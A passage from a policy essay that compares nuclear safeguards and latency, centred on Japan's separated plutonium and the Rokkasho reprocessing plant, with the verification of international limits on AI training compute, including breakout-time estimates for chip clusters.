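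Such a rule would punish some innocent developers. If the network tested 200 sites once a day and each test had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, there would be 73 false alarms a year. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping 10,000 chips for two days would cost about $1 million. Requiring two independent instruments to agree would reduce false alarms to about one every 14 years, but if each instrument detected 90 per cent of violations, the pair would detect only 81 per cent. Compensating wrongly stopped developers from a fund paid for by licence fees may be better than making the alarm less sensitive.

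Politics would also return when governments chose the thresholds. They would negotiate over what counted as unusual, and each would look for a threshold that rarely affected its own companies. They should agree on the thresholds before the first alarm and let technical staff, not the Board, decide whether a reading has crossed one.

Some responses to an alarm should be more automatic than others. A visit is not an accusation and does little damage, so it should need no vote. A temporary stop does more damage, and could continue until inspectors were satisfied or two thirds of the Board voted to lift it. The developer's allies would then have to win a vote to end the stop early, as Iran's allies had to win one to prevent the snapback of UN sanctions. Withdrawing a licence would end a company's main business, so it should happen only after a hearing and an ordinary vote.

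Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because the sanctions applied to Iran. The United States and China would have to accept automatic stops in their own data centres, and either government could order a developer to keep its machines running and keep inspectors out. An alarm could not prevent that, but it could alert every member government at the same time, giving them about a month to respond before a 37-day run finished.

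## What a compliant state can still do

An alarm is useful only against somebody who has broken a rule. A state can come close to having a bomb without breaking any if it has the material, plants and engineers but has not yet used them for a weapon. Specialists call this latency, meaning the ability to build something prohibited quickly while following every rule until deciding to build it.

Safeguards do little to limit nuclear latency, a state's capacity to build a bomb quickly. Inspectors check how a state uses its nuclear material, but neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements set a maximum for how much it may own. The treaty calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right", which many governments take to include enrichment and reprocessing. A country with one small research reactor and a country with ten tonnes of separated plutonium can therefore both receive the broader conclusion,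 although the second could make a bomb much sooner. Inspection gives other governments a good chance of finding out when that country starts to make one.

### Japan's 44 tonnes

Japan has by far the most separated plutonium of any country without nuclear weapons. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), which Japan's Cabinet Office published in August, gives the total at the end of 2025 as 44.4 tonnes. About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France.

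At the IAEA's 8 kilograms per significant quantity, the total is about 5,550 significant quantities, of which some 1,240 are in Japan. Japan could not build 5,550 bombs, because more than three quarters of the plutonium is in two countries that have nuclear weapons of their own and would not hand it over for a Japanese one. Much of the rest is blended with uranium in mixed-oxide (MOX) powder or finished MOX fuel. Japan would first have to separate the two chemically and turn the plutonium into metal, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three weeks if the workshops were ready.

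The plutonium also comes from power reactors. Only about two thirds of it is fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241), whereas weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239. The other isotopes give off heat, as well as stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. A good designer can work around this, and the United States has said it exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. So the quality of the plutonium would make a Japanese bomb harder to build, but not impossible.

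Even with the metal, Japan would need a tested design, detonators and a missile or aircraft to carry the weapon. In 2006 a Japanese newspaper reported on an internal government study which estimated that a prototype warhead would take three to five years. But in 2016 Joe Biden, then the American vice-president, said Japan could build a weapon "virtually overnight". The true time is probably somewhere in between and would depend on how much work Japan had done in advance.

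### Why the stock has barely fallen

Japan has little fuel of its own, so it planned to get more energy from imported uranium by building fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. Its electricity companies sent spent fuel to Britain and France to have the plutonium extracted. The breeder program never got past a prototype, Monju, which leaked sodium in 1995 and hardly ran again before the government decided in 2016 to scrap it.

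The companies turned to burning the plutonium as MOX in ordinary reactors, and in 2009 they aimed to have 16 to 18 reactors doing so by 2015. The Fukushima accident in 2011 shut down the whole industry for years. Four reactors can now use MOX, and together they could consume about 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to a planning document submitted to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission. At that rate, the existing stock would take 21 years to use up.

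In practice they use less. In February 2022 the companies expected to use 1.0 tonne of plutonium in fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2026, and 2.1 tonnes in fiscal year 2026 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, 2023). They used none in fiscal year 2025 and now expect to use 0.7 tonnes in fiscal year 2026. One reason is the plutonium's location. Japan's largest holding is in Britain, which closed its MOX factory in 2011, so it cannot be made into fuel there. The owners of two of the four reactors had no fresh MOX fuel in store at the end of 2025.

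In July 2018 Japan promised to reduce its plutonium stock, then about 47 tonnes. It already had a long-standing principle of not possessing plutonium without a specific purpose. Under the new policy, it also asked the electricity companies and the national research agency to publish their plans for using plutonium every year. The body that organises reprocessing has to match the amount separated to the amount needed, and the industry minister has to approve its plan after consulting the Atomic Energy Commission.

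This restrains production but sets no maximum number of tonnes. In its yearly opinion, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) forecasts 43.7 tonnes for March 2027, 43.6 for March 2028 and up to 45.0 for March 2029. It accepts the increase as temporary, because newly separated plutonium takes about four years to reach a power station as fuel. If a plant separated 3.2 tonnes a year and each batch waited four years, about 12.8 tonnes (1,600 significant quantities) would always be waiting for use, even if the reactors used every kilogram on time.

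The amount of separated plutonium inside Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes in 2025, although the country separated none that year. The increase came from 32 MOX fuel assemblies that France had made for Kansai Electric's Takahama power station. They contained about 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium, or 160 significant quantities. Japan can burn this fuel only after bringing it home, so it has to increase its domestic stock temporarily to reduce its total.

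### The plant at Rokkasho

Whether the stock grows will depend mostly on the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Construction began in 1993, and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, meant to finish in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) counts 27 postponements since then and gives the current deadline as the end of March 2027. The early delays came mainly from equipment faults, and the later ones from the stricter safety rules that followed Fukushima. A furnace that seals radioactive waste in glass delayed test operations for about three and a half years. The operator now wants to demonstrate the furnace's performance after the plant is officially complete, which the regulator may not allow.

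The operator finished explaining its detailed design to the regulator on 8 June 2026, more than half a year late, and Kyodo reported that it was unclear when the review would end. Four days later Kansai Electric, one of the plant's customers, said the target date was unchanged. Kyodo also reported that in July an official of the national energy agency told the governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, that the plant might be late again. At the end of July the operator was still preparing documents for its amended application.

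According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), if the plant opens on time, it should separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in late fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2030, running at half its capacity, it should separate 3.2 tonnes. The yearly figures in the operator's plan add up to 5.9 tonnes by March 2031. By then the MOX factory next door would have made its first fuel, containing 2.0 tonnes of plutonium.

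### Japan's defence and its critics

Japan's main argument is that it hides nothing. It accepts IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and has an Additional Protocol, and in June 2026 it again received the broader conclusion. IAEA inspectors made 25 complementary access visits in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Japan has published its plutonium figures every year since 1994, in more detail than the international guidelines ask for. The latest report includes the material unaccounted for, a shortage of 3.2 kilograms at the reprocessing plants. Neither plant was operating, however, and keeping the figure small will be much harder once Rokkasho is dissolving fuel.

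The case for reprocessing is about energy and waste. In its *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026), the Japan Atomic Energy Commission points out that a few suppliers dominate uranium enrichment, and that Russia alone provided 38 per cent of the world's enrichment in 2022. The Commission estimates that a tonne of spent fuel can yield about 100 kilograms of MOX fuel and 130 kilograms of fuel from recovered uranium. Reprocessing should also cut the volume of the most radioactive waste to about a quarter. The Commission puts the cost of reprocessing and making MOX at roughly 5 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

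These are respectable reasons for wanting a fuel cycle, but they do not explain why Japan should separate more plutonium now. Japan already has enough to last 21 years at the fastest rate its reactors could use it, so adding more brings no energy security. The panel's 2023 article also criticized the timing, saying the companies' plan for using plutonium was obsolete almost at once because one company had indefinitely postponed using MOX at its reactor and another had delayed opening a new reactor meant to burn it. Other countries may also cite the precedent. South Korea has long wanted American consent to reprocess its own fuel, and the United States would find it awkward to explain why Japan may do so and South Korea may not.

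China's criticism goes much further. EurAsian Times' *Japan Could Surpass U.S. & Russia With 5,500 Nuclear Warheads* (2026), an opinion article, describes a full-page report in China's military newspaper in March. The newspaper warned that Japan could become a nuclear-armed state "in an extremely short period of time". The arithmetic behind its figure of 5,500 warheads is correct, and the total includes Japan's plutonium in Britain and France. Two Chinese organisations had claimed in January that Japan might already have made weapon-grade plutonium in secret. The article offers no evidence for this, and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material in Japan. China last reported its own civilian plutonium for 2016, which weakens its criticism of Japanese secrecy.

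### Does Japan want the option of a bomb?

A government might keep a civilian plutonium programme partly as a hedge, so that it could build weapons if its situation became desperate. A Japanese Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969 recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons while not having them for the time being. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued that nuclear power stations gave Japan a "tacit" nuclear deterrent.

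More recent remarks are weaker evidence because they concerned American nuclear weapons and met strong opposition in Japan. In 2022 former prime minister Shinzo Abe suggested an arrangement for sharing these weapons. The current prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has written that Japan's ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country is increasingly unrealistic.

Official studies in the late 1960s and in 1995 concluded that Japan would be worse off with its own nuclear weapons, which is evidence against the idea that it is keeping the option open as a hedge. In 2016 Japan also sent the United States more than 300 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility, much of it better suited to bombs than the plutonium in its power reactor fuel. A government preserving a nuclear option would be very unlikely to give up its best material.

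Domestic commitments and financial incentives could also explain the history of Rokkasho. Aomori accepted the country's spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and the operator promised in 1998 to remove the fuel if reprocessing became impossible. Cancelling the plant could therefore leave power stations with nowhere to send their spent fuel. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024) adds that electricity customers pay for the delays, so the company loses little by continuing. The evidence suggests that some politicians value the latent capability, but not that the government built the stock to obtain it.

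Other governments cannot rely on that judgement for ever, because a later Japanese government could want something different and would inherit the same plutonium.

### Limiting what a state can do

Governments have tried three ways of reducing latency, all of which go beyond inspection.

The most direct remedy is to limit stocks and equipment. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 per cent, and could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspection alone could not have done this, but Iran accepted the limits only for 10 to 15 years and in return for an end to sanctions. Japan's 2018 policy on plutonium is milder. A fixed maximum would be stronger, though it would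 have to allow for the four years between separation and use unless the industry shortened that gap.

A second approach is to guarantee fuel supplies, so that a country has less reason to make its own. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan that could run one large reactor for about three years. The reserve might persuade a country with a small nuclear programme not to build an enrichment plant. It would have little effect on Japan, which has already spent decades building its fuel cycle and also wants somewhere to put its spent fuel.

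Several countries can also own a sensitive plant together. Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, did 30 per cent of the world's enrichment in 2022. If one of the three governments wanted to use a plant for weapons, it would have to seize the plant openly from its partners. But shared ownership can spread knowledge, as Khan's theft of the Dutch centrifuge designs showed. Partners can reduce that risk by letting only one supplier see inside the machines.

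A state is more restrained when another country holds its nuclear material than when an inspector seals it. Inspectors watch the 9.9 tonnes of plutonium that Japan keeps at home, but France and Britain could refuse to release the 34.5 tonnes they hold for Japan, so that plutonium is already under something a little like shared control.

### A developer with a million chips

An AI developer could follow every rule and still be much closer to a forbidden model than Japan is to a bomb. Suppose an agreement forbids training any model with 10^27 FLOP or more, ten times the limit in the earlier examples. The developer has declared all its chips and uses them to serve customers. How long would the forbidden run take if its government left the agreement or the developer stopped obeying it?

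A developer with 100,000 of the same chips (10^15 operations a second each, at 40 per cent of full speed) does 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reaches 10^27 operations in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. The table gives the results for other clusters and for two lower limits.

| Chips | 10^27 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 290 days | 32 days |
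| 100,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3.2 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 8 hours |

The 29 days a million chips would need for the training run happens to be about the same as the one month in which the IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium. Inspectors who only barely met that standard might not report the violation until the day the run finished, when the same chips could start running copies of the model.

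These times are somewhat optimistic for the developer. Chips fail, a run across a million of them might not reach 40 per cent, and the finished model would need further training. But the developer would already have its engineers, software, data and electricity in daily use. Nearly everything needed for a forbidden training run is also needed for a lawful one, whereas Japan, as far as anybody knows, has never built the non-nuclear parts of a bomb.

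Stored weights could shorten a run of 10^27 FLOP, which takes 29 days on a million chips. If the developer had lawfully trained a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, it could load the weights and finish the remaining 10^26 in 2.9 days. The time saved depends on how close the lawful limit is to the level governments consider dangerous. If the licence had stopped all models at 10^26 FLOP, the stored weights would shorten the run only from 29 days to 26. Governments should therefore leave a wide gap between the two levels.

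Better training methods would also shorten the run, and a developer can look for them in small, lawful experiments. At the threefold yearly progress assumed earlier, the 29-day run on a million chips would take about three days after two years. Inspectors could see every chip and every declared run and still not know that the required time had fallen. The developer might not know exactly how far it had fallen until it tried the run.

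### Keeping the breakout time long

An AI agreement could set a minimum breakout time and use it to calculate how many chips each developer may have. If governments wanted at least 90 days to detect a run of 10^27 FLOP, argue about it and respond, no developer could have more than about 320,000 chips able to work together. With threefold progress each year, the limit would fall to about 36,000 after two years.

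Developers would object that they need their chips to serve customers, and many would be right. Japan's fuel cycle raises the same difficulty, because ordinary use requires a large stock of nuclear material. The slow links between groups of 128 chips, described earlier, would restrict developers less than a limit on the number of chips. The owner of a site with a million chips would have to rewire about 7,800 groups before starting a normal training run, and cameras and visiting inspectors would probably notice that work. Sites licensed to train large models would still need a limit on size.

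Governments could also spread a developer's chips over several countries, much as Japan's plutonium is spread over three. If 700,000 of its million chips were abroad and the host governments switched them off, the remaining 300,000 would need 96 days instead of 29 to do the same work. A stricter version, which has no equivalent at nuclear plants, would stop the chips unless several governments approved their continued operation every week. This would depend on locks that the owner could not bypass, which nobody has yet shown to be secure against a state. It would also let one government shut down another country's AI services during an unrelated dispute.

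Guaranteed computing time on shared clusters is a gentler option that could work for countries with few chips. It would reduce the number of places where a forbidden run could start quickly. The United States and China would probably not give up their own clusters for it, just as Japan has not given up Rokkasho for the promise of fuel from abroad.

None of these limits requires proof that a developer plans to cheat, which would be as hard to establish as the purpose of Japan's plutonium. But the two leading countries would have to accept them at the same time. If one reduced its largest clusters first, the other could finish a forbidden run sooner than its rival.
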